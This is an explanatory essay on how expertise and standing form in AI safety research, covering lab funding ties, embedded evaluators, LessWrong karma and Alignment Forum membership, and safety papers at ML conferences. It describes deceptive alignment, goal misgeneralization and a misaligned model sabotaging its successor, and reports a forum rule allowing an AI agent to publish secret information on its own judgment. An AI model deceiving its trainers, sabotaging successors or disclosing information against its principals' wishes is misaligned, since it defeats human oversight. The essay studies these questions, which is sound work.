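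Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than from the research it funded. It also thought that a close relationship with a leading AI company would give work on AI risk more "legitimacy" and improve career options for people who wanted to do it. It was therefore deliberately helping to create the standing that company safety work later had.

Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI by this time but were still technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships at the end of its announcement, which OpenAI's staff had reviewed before publication. It also wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations for such a partnership largely because of its technical advisors' views.

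These ties don't show that the choice was wrong, and OpenAI did become about as important as Open Philanthropy thought it might. But readers could consider the ties only because Open Philanthropy had published them. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees.

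Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with Olah and others. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime MIRI donor, led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy gives away, also invested. Two of the main funders of independent AI safety research therefore had a financial stake in one of the companies whose staff counted as experts.

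### Who ranked above Conjecture

In 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and others had founded the year before to work on alignment. They worried, among other things, that governments might take Conjecture's staff for leading experts. When a reader asked what they meant by "experts", the critics replied that they did not put Conjecture on the same level as researchers on the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, at the nonprofits ARC and Redwood Research, or at university groups such as Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. This was mainly because they thought Conjecture's research was poor. They also said many senior researchers had given them the impression that the community did not consider it a top organisation.

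Conjecture was itself a company, so working for a company evidently did not give researchers standing unless the community already respected that company's research. Readers had to take this account of the community's opinion on trust, because the critics who gave it named neither themselves nor the senior researchers.

A researcher at Russell's centre objected in the comments, although the ranking favoured him. He thought an expert who advises governments should have thought deeply about the problem, know the range of opinions in the field and understand AI more generally. From Leahy's talks and podcasts, he judged that Leahy did decently well on these points. He could think of people he would call more expert, but closer to ten than a hundred. He also found it strange to rank people by employer. Some of his colleagues worked entirely on existential safety while others hardly thought about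 safety, and he did not want anyone to defer to him over somebody from Conjecture just because of where he worked.

In Collins and Evans's terms, the critics were judging contributory expertise, and the quality of a person's research is the right test of that. An official who wants to know what the field thinks may need only someone with interactional expertise, who may have published little. The commenter recognised that such a person could do harm by presenting controversial views as the field's consensus. He did not know whether Conjecture did this, and the critics did not accuse it of this in their reply.

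### What the employer wants

A company that sells AI has an interest in what its safety researchers say about it. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs ARC, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure there, but that this would probably be harder now. From about 2022, as competition increased, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish.

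One former OpenAI employee described the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may block. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both spoke anonymously, so readers can't check their accounts.

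If they are right, company papers can mislead even when each one is accurate. Suppose half of a company's safety findings are reassuring and half are alarming, and it publishes 90% of the reassuring ones but only 30% of the alarming ones. Three-quarters of the published findings will then be reassuring.

People could not always speak freely after leaving, either. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

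Companies also tend to employ people who share their outlook. Somebody who thinks nobody should build more capable AI is unlikely to apply to a company that is building it, so if nearly all company researchers agree that the work should continue, that is weak evidence that it should. Transformer, whose own main funder is Open Philanthropy (since renamed), describes a field in which researchers and funders in a few cities share friends, offices and partners. Its sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith.

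### Outsiders working inside

Defenders of company research reply that somebody has to study the newest models, and that only insiders can. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, explains what this misses. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time a misaligned model might try to sabotage its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model alone.

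This is a strong argument for working inside the company, but people can do so without being its employees. METR began evaluating OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2023. It takes no payment for this, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

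Anthropic then went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can make them remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

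METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR was at least allowed to say that the evidence was missing, so readers know how much they are relying on its judgment.

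METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An employee with the same doubts might not have been able to publish them.

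OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September 2026. In November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed them but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months at OpenAI and limited access. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks and covers only OpenAI's internal alignment tests. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment,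 with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

People also disagree about whether these evaluators are outsiders. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. That experience helps them understand what they find there, but it also gives critics a reason to doubt their independence. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but friendships with its employees are not ruled out.

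Gyges also objected that METR was too small and had no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but examiners have legal powers and a bank can't remove them. METR's staff had earlier warned against assuming that it had official oversight of AI companies. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

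## Karma, membership and citation on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

From 2009, anyone could write on LessWrong, including people with no degree and no job at an AI company. Readers could judge an essay without knowing who employed the author, and because many members used pseudonyms, they often had little information beyond the essay itself. In 2018 the site's developers added the Alignment Forum, where the software separates a small group of approved researchers from everybody else.

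### Yudkowsky's Sequences

Yudkowsky started posting on Overcoming Bias in 2006, wrote almost every day for several years, and moved to LessWrong when it opened. These essays became known as the Sequences and later filled a long book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. They cover what counts as evidence, common errors of judgment and how to change one's mind, with many examples from AI, physics and moral philosophy. In *LessWrong FAQ*, Ruby (2019) credits Yudkowsky's writing with attracting many people interested in both rationality and AI safety.

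Readers who admired the essays often took them as a reason to trust Yudkowsky about AI. This was partly reasonable, because readers who knew some psychology or physics could check the posts on those subjects, and a writer who is careful there is probably more careful elsewhere too. But those posts mostly explained what other people had found, which requires only what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. On Friendly AI, Yudkowsky was proposing something new, and readers had much less to check it against. Karnofsky similarly complained in 2012 that essays about rationality don't show that their author is rational.

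The Sequences also became more or less required reading. Ruby, a member of the site's team, tells new users that quick downvotes probably mean they are breaking a norm or "ignoring expected knowledge on the site". A machine learning professor who had not read the Sequences could therefore make a worse start on LessWrong than a student who had.

### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

From about 2015, MIRI's mathematical agenda had its own website, the Agent Foundations Forum. The Alignment Forum replaced it and also covered other approaches. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, a test version appeared on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018), the lead developer of LessWrong, wrote on MIRI's blog that a core goal of the forum was to make it easier for new people to start technical research.

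Anybody can read the forum, but few can post on it directly. The rules in *Welcome & FAQ!* date from August 2021 and are still posted. There are three ways in:

1. A member posts or comments directly, without review. The software copies everything to LessWrong, where people who are not members can reply.
2. A non-member posts on LessWrong. If a member or an administrator thinks the post or comment is suitable, they promote it to the Alignment Forum, and the author can then answer comments on it there.
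3. A non-member submits something to the Alignment Forum. It appears on LessWrong at once, and the administrators decide within three days whether to accept it. If they reject it, they give a reason of at least one sentence.

In 2021 the Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members. They came from MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and a few similar places, or worked with people from them. Doing alignment research for a living was not enough to qualify, "even if you are doing really great work". The administrators were likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about a person's work, and they recommended first writing many good posts on LessWrong. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator describes going through a candidate's comments and asking, "would I reliably promote content like this?" The moderator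 found it harder to explain what made a comment helpful.

None of these rules mentions a degree. A self-taught person could become a member by writing well for long enough, and good credentials did not guarantee membership. In 2020 a doctoral student who worked on interpretability applied twice and got no answer. The student applied a third time while writing a review of 70 papers with Owen Shen, who was already a member. They finished the review in April 2021, and Shen had to post it and answer the comments because the software did not let non-member co-authors reply.

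The student then complained publicly, in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had needed about six months and a personal contact to learn how people became members. The student worried that the forum would look like an "old boys' club", and that other AI researchers, who already thought the safety community held fringe beliefs, would take it even less seriously if they learned how membership worked. It also seemed odd to the student that people had to go through a website about rationality to join a research forum.

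A member of the site's team apologised for the bad experience and promised to fix the software. The team had never meant to answer each application, and used applications to help decide whom to invite. Members can promote other people's work, so membership was closer to being a curator than an author, and the team gave it only to people it trusted highly. When the team was planning the forum, almost every researcher it consulted had refused to take part in an open one because discussion on open forums was so poor. Earlier alignment forums had mostly failed for lack of participants, and many of the researchers the team wanted were already reading LessWrong.

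These are good reasons for a selective forum, but the student had a good answer to the comparison with academia. Anybody can submit a paper to a conference and, if it is accepted, discuss it there. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. That August the forum introduced direct submissions, with a deadline and a reason for each rejection. This met some of the student's requests, but membership still depended on trust.

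### How votes count

Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down. Ruby asks them to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this", which is not quite the same as "this is correct". A user's karma is the total score of all their posts and comments.

Each vote can be ordinary or strong, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. These are some of the values given by jimrandomh, in *Vote Strength*:

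| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If three members with 25,000 karma each strongly upvote a post and 20 newcomers with no karma each downvote it, the votes total +10 (30 points minus 20), although 20 of the 23 voters downvoted it. If those 20 had 100 karma each and used strong votes, they would subtract 60 points and the total would be −30. Seniority matters a lot, but so does how readily people use strong votes. Somebody with 100 karma who uses them on everything has more influence than a senior member who always casts ordinary votes. One member whose strong vote was worth 10 points rarely used it on comments, where it felt enormous. Another worried that anyone who suspected others of overusing strong votes had a reason to do the same.

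The weighting also reinforces itself slightly. Upvotes from ten newcomers give an author 10 karma, which raises the author's strong vote from 1 to 2. Strong upvotes from ten members with 25,000 karma give the author 100 karma, which raises the strong vote to 3. The effect soon weakens, because each further point of voting power takes more karma than the last.

Ruby justifies weighted voting by saying that people who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more influence than those who have just signed up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, including universalism, which puts method above authority. Weighted voting seems to breach this norm. Journal editors also give some people's opinions far more weight than others' when they choose reviewers, but they look for reviewers who know the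 paper's subject. On LessWrong, a person can earn 25,000 karma with essays on psychology and then cast a ten-point vote on a post about neural networks.

The Alignment Forum partly solves this by keeping a separate score, marked with the Greek letter omega, that only people with voting rights on the forum can change. A post can therefore be popular on LessWrong and score poorly among alignment researchers, and LessWrong readers can see both scores.

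### Marks of standing above karma

Regular readers also paid attention to things that scores didn't record, most immediately who replied. A long answer from a well-known researcher, even a critical one, showed that the researcher had thought the post worth their time. When several Alignment Forum members discussed a non-member's post on LessWrong, the forum's administrators took that as a sign that the post belonged on the Alignment Forum.

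LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. More than half usually opened the email. In the site's annual review, members vote again on older posts after they have had time to see which ones lasted. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* summarised forum posts alongside conference papers, which put the two on an equal footing for its readers.

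Reading lists probably had the most influence on beginners. The forum's guide recommends four introductions to the field, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, Paul Christiano of ARC, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind. One reader who came to the guide in late 2021 took it literally and began with the first, on MIRI's theory of agents, which was a confusing place to start. Commenters later pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. A member of the team agreed that the list needed updating, but the four introductions are still there. A place on such a list shows that somebody respected the work when the list was made, which may have been years ago.

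Citation in a formal paper carried more weight outside the community. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how writing about AI affects the models that train on it, cites *Simulators*, a forum post from September 2022. The post was published under the name janus, so anyone who cited it had to rely on its argument rather than on a CV. Other forum ideas became conference papers. Forum profiles have also begun to appear next to academic ones. *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement of a planned journal for the field, introduces Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, with links to his Google Scholar, Alignment Forum and LessWrong profiles. Irving had already worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and hardly needed the forum profiles to establish his credibility, but the organisers evidently thought readers would want them.

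Writing on LessWrong could also lead to a job. Muehlhauser was still a newcomer when he posted his long, well-referenced arguments about journals there in early 2011. Before the end of the year, he was executive director of the Singularity Institute, which he had publicly criticized. His posts showed that he could read a large literature and explain it clearly, an ability he thought the institute badly needed, but they can't have been the whole reason he was hired, since they didn't show whether he could run an organization.

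### What karma measures

In the third quarter of 2019, the LessWrong team made growth in a karma-based metric its only goal. *[Team Update] Why we spent Q3 optimizing for karma* explains that the team chose this "simple, imperfect" metric because its real aims, such as intellectual progress, were broad, slow and hard to measure.

The annual reviews allow a rough test of karma. In the first, which covered posts from 2018, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. The correlation between a post's original karma and its review result was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. At 0.36, karma accounted for about an eighth of the variation in results. The correlation across all posts is probably higher, because the review included only posts that members had nominated, and leaving out posts that nobody liked tends to lower a correlation. On the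 Effective Altruism Forum, which uses the same software, a user compared karma with the results of a review of the previous decade's posts and found a correlation of 0.47.

Karma therefore only weakly predicts which posts the same community will value a year or more later. One reader of the results saw hardly any pattern above about 150 points, and suspected that people upvote popular posts because they are popular. Another explanation is that popular posts stay on the front page longer, so more people see them. Comments have a similar problem, since early ones collect votes while most people are still reading, and a better one posted a week later may go unnoticed. A member tested whether the first comment under a post influenced the post's score. A simple analysis found a fairly large effect, but a more careful one was inconclusive.

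None of these figures measures whether highly rated posts are right. Largely the same people give karma and vote in the reviews, so an error they share would raise both a post's karma and its review score. A better test would compare karma with evidence from outside the community, such as whether an experiment later confirmed what a post predicted.

Critics have said that insiders mainly reward one another. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was astonished to learn that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders, and asked whether anyone else saw how this encouraged groupthink. Someone replied that LessWrong is meant to be "something like a walled garden", with walls low enough to climb. A LessWrong reader who went through the Alignment Forum's membership list thought it represented one viewpoint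 much better than it represented the field, although the badges and separate karma made members look like officially approved experts. Others complained that a discussion site will reward clever argument over experiments.

The groupthink objection is strongest when applied to how members are chosen. Existing members choose new ones whose work excites them, and those new members then help choose the next. This can narrow the range of opinion even without favouritism towards friends, because people find work more exciting when it builds on their own assumptions. The forum surveyed 34 early users on how often they wanted to see different kinds of work. New theoretical work in the style of MIRI or Russell's centre scored 4.4 out of 5, work in the style of the companies' safety teams 4.2, and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive only 2.2. The respondents had joined a forum that had just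 replaced MIRI's own, so a preference for MIRI's kind of work was to be expected.

The forum's administrators consider it an improvement on journals and conferences because publication is immediate and many people rate the work, a process they compare to peer review. It is faster, and criticism appears under the post, where the next reader will see it. This can work very well, as it did for MIRI's 2013 draft on probability. But a vote takes a second and comes without reasons, and nobody has to check a proof before voting for it. Authors with more than 2,000 karma can also delete comments from their own posts and ban people from commenting on them, although the site logs this publicly.

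Formal papers on alignment often lack independent checks too, so the contrast with forum posts is weaker than it sounds. In a pilot study, Navaie found that none of ten such papers cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

Defenders can also point to dissenting posts that were popular. Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history, and a later post offering to bet money against people who expected human-level AI soon was also very popular. So members do reward well-argued disagreement. But both posts shared much of the community's outlook. Karnofsky thought AI carried enormous risks, and a person can bet on slow progress and still expect an eventual disaster. The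 posts' success is weaker evidence of how the community would treat somebody who rejected the whole subject.

### Posts written by AI

Karma, membership and citation all depended on readers being able to learn something about a person from their writing. By 2025 anybody could use a language model to produce a fluent essay on alignment in a minute, and LessWrong was receiving more and more posts that seemed to be written that way.

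*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which the moderators adopted in March 2025, barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Established users could have an AI help them if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. They were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. One commenter was unsure what this meant for comments written with Claude. In the same discussion, a comment that Claude had helped to write had 13 upvotes, while a comment that the commenter had written alone had one. Two comments are very little evidence, but they show why a reader might stop treating karma as a sign of the author's ability.

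The moderators later admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. By mid-March 2026 they had replaced it with the rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in a marked block that names the model, but they may still use AI for research or light editing without a label. The software now automatically rejects established users' posts that score too high on an AI detector, as it already did with newcomers' posts.

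The moderators' main reason was that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim should not have to answer that they didn't write the sentence and, on reflection, aren't that confident. Even accurate AI text misleads readers about what the author knows.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the rules lumped together very different kinds of AI help. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it in his own style, and edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written, and readers would have skipped them as "slop". The moderators answered that tidying dictation was fine and that all four posts he had listed scored zero on their detector. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as much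 as if they had written it themselves. A moderator didn't trust people to judge this correctly. Nanda asked whether experienced users with high karma might be better at it than newcomers, and the moderator said they were, but still got it wrong too often.

AI agents, programs that can use the site by themselves, can't ordinarily build up standing of their own. Under the 2025 rules, which remain in force, an agent needs a person with an existing account to be the primary author, put real work into the post and vouch for it. The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has information few people know and has concluded, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret.

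## Safety papers at machine learning conferences, from 2016

Machine learning professors cared about papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and for years safety researchers had almost none. Professors who had never read the Alignment Forum had no reason to value a researcher's score there. When Muehlhauser argued for academic publishing in 2011, he mostly had philosophy journals in mind. Machine learning reviewers usually expect experiments, and "Concrete Problems" suggested some in 2016.

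### Workshops first

Safety researchers often started with workshops, small meetings that a large conference hosts alongside its main programme. Workshop reviewers are less strict, and authors can normally submit an improved version to a main conference later. In 2016 Steinhardt helped organise one at ICML called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a title unlikely to put off people who disliked talk of superintelligence. AAAI also hosted safety workshops from 2019, as did IJCAI, another large AI conference.

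*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) called safety workshops "a regular fixture" of NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, but noted that safety had no independent conference. Fairness researchers in machine learning had also started with a workshop at ICML, which had grown into a separate conference, now called FAccT.

Safety has gained some venues since then. AAAI opened a special track for safe and robust AI in 2023, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now publishes conference proceedings. But *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 97% of the safety papers were at the seven general conferences on machine learning or language processing. The other three conferences were on ethics and society, so the figure leaves out specialised safety venues.

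Publishing at machine learning conferences probably helped the field's credibility, because a safety paper accepted at NeurIPS had satisfied reviewers from across machine learning. At a separate safety conference, safety researchers would mostly have reviewed one another's work.

### Learning from short clips

An early success came from a team at OpenAI and DeepMind. At NeurIPS in 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took up the problem of training a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People recognise a well-scrambled egg, but they would struggle to define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings. The method works as follows:

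1. The program attempts the task, and the software records clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. The program learns to get high scores from the predictor, which produces new clips to compare.

The predictor turns its scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first clip. If r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the probability is:

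P(first clip preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the predictor gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. If people keep choosing the second clip, training changes the scores. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Reviewers already knew how to judge this kind of experiment. Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that other researchers used. Each had an official score, which they hid from the program during training and used afterwards to measure its performance. They compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program sees the official score. With 700 human comparisons, their method nearly matched ordinary learning on all the robotics tasks. The Atari results were mixed. The program did better than ordinary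 learning at a racing game, but never got past the first level of Q\*bert.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. In these tests, software with access to the official score chose between the clips in place of people. When it compared clips only at the beginning of training, the program being trained sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The main weakness in the evidence was that each result with real human feedback came from a single run, while the other results were averages of three or five runs.

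Finally, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no official score. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The paper mentions worries about misaligned AI in a few sentences of its introduction and cites Bostrom and Russell. A reviewer could ignore those sentences and still want the method, because almost anyone who builds AI wants it to do what people ask. The paper's acceptance therefore showed that safety researchers could do good machine learning, but not that reviewers shared their worries. AI companies later used versions of the method to train chatbots.

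### From a forum argument to an ICML paper

In June 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) argued that a trained system may pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. MIRI supported the research, which appeared on the Alignment Forum and on arXiv.

Training searches through possible neural networks for one that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting network might itself search through possible plans for those that best serve some goal. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Programmers choose the goal of the training, but they don't directly choose the network's own goal. Training only makes sure that the network's goal led to good results in the situations that came up during training.

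Hubinger and colleagues' simplest example is a program that learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the program may skilfully find a red object and ignore the door. They used the term *pseudo-alignment* for cases where a program's goal matches its trainers' goal only in training. In the case that worried them most, *deceptive alignment*, the network has learned what its trainers want and does it only as a means to some other goal.

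The paper supported its argument with definitions, thought experiments and a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who often want other things. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the comparison would not hold up under intense scrutiny. A machine learning researcher could find the argument plausible and still ask whether anyone had observed the problem it described.

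AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting in the field, then brought together a group that tried to produce an example. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward by reaching a coin that is always at the far right. After training an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, they moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

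They trained other agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often it moved during training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and chests were twice as common as keys. When the group made keys twice as common as chests, the agent collected every key, although half of them were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. Matthew Barnett had suggested this second game on the Alignment Forum, and one of the group's maze experiments came from a forum post by Hubinger.

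*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* was a main-track paper at ICML in 2022. A version with the same title, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, was on the conference's programme in 2021. The paper was meant to persuade machine learning researchers of a problem that already seemed obvious to many alignment researchers.

| | In 2019 | In the ICML paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | A system may learn a goal that only matched the reward in training | The same claim, again with the comparison to evolution |
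| Renamed | "Pseudo-alignment" | "Goal misgeneralization" |
| Measured | An imaginary maze with red doors | Agents playing small video games |
| Dropped | Networks that search for plans, and may deceive | Mentioned, but not tested |

The problem's name changed twice. The 2021 version called it an "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed the final term, partly to avoid confusion with cases where designers choose the wrong reward.

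David Krueger, a professor who joined after the 2021 preprint, proposed a formal definition and made major contributions to the writing. His definition involves calculating whether an agent's movements look more like those of something heading for a goal or of a device with fixed responses. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. According to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

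The conference version also contained a result that would have been hard to reach by argument. One part of the CoinRun agent chooses moves, and another estimates how well the game is going. The estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. So the part that chose moves had learned to go right, and the part that made the estimate had learned to value reaching the wall, but neither had learned to get the coin.

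Sceptics can object that the coin and the end of the level always went together in training, so the agent could not have learned which one its designers cared about. Koch and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021 and replied that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. Machine learning researchers also already knew that systems pick up misleading patterns. For example, a program that learns to recognise cows from photographs of Alpine pastures may miss a cow on a beach. The new experiments added an example of an agent that stayed competent while doing the wrong thing, which could be more dangerous than one that simply fails.

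In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result, though the check was not completely independent because Shah had advised the original group. They also found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to follow it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) used the game to test a possible fix, an algorithm that keeps learning in the new levels without reward feedback.

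The ICML paper is therefore strong evidence that trained systems can competently pursue the wrong goal. Because it provides no evidence that large systems search for plans of their own or deceive their trainers, citing it in support of the whole 2019 argument goes beyond what the reviewers checked.

### How many papers?

Counts of safety papers depend heavily on the definition of safety. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) included research on any technique for making AI beneficial and found a significant increase since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found increasing growth since 2016, with many papers on how a program can learn by trial and error without causing damage.

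ETO, a research group that tracks scientific publications, defined AI safety very broadly. It trained a program to pick out relevant articles from a huge collection, and the results in *The state of global AI safety research* included work on gender bias, fairness and explaining a model's decisions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the figures and estimated that safety was still only about 2% of AI research.

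Two recent counts, one by Silva and one reported in the LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, are much narrower. Both used a language model to search titles and abstracts for research on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems.

| Study | What it counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Almost anything related, including fairness | About 45,000 articles in 2018–2023, with annual output up 312% |
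| Roytburg and Miller | Papers matching safety keywords, including robustness and explainability | 2,874 papers purely on safety at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Misalignment and highly capable systems | From 9 papers in 2019 to 744 in 2025 at three conferences |
| Silva | Much the same | From 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 at ten conferences |

By ETO's definition, annual output roughly quadrupled in five years. The LessWrong count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023, and then more than sevenfold in two years. These results are compatible. Suppose a narrow topic grows from 10 papers to 300 while related research grows from 1,000 to 3,000. The narrow count rises 30-fold, but the combined count only about threefold. Fairness and explainability were already large subjects in 2018, so including them hides how small alignment research was at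 the start.

Conferences have also grown, so the share of papers is more informative than the number. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 6.1% in 2025. The 2026 share, which does not yet include NeurIPS, was 8.3%. Language models sometimes misclassify papers, and when Silva had a second model check which papers were really about safety or ethics, the two models agreed only moderately after correcting for chance. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but such errors could hardly explain so large an increase.

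How papers are collected can reverse an apparent trend. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. The forum was growing quickly, but the number of arXiv papers seemed to collapse after 2019. They suspected that their list, which extended a collection made in 2020, had missed newer work, so they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. This added 4,621 papers, and the expanded list showed rapid growth instead of a collapse.

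### Who writes them

These studies contain some information about affiliations and funding, but none gives the authors' degrees, so they don't show how many authors lack a doctorate.

The LessWrong study checked safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had one. The search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations, but most safety papers at these conferences now come from people with no known tie to the community that started the field.

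Many people who publish on safety may not stay in the field. Roytburg and Miller's data include 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, and about one in eight of them had more than one paper in the dataset. Some of the others were surely students or newcomers who will write more.

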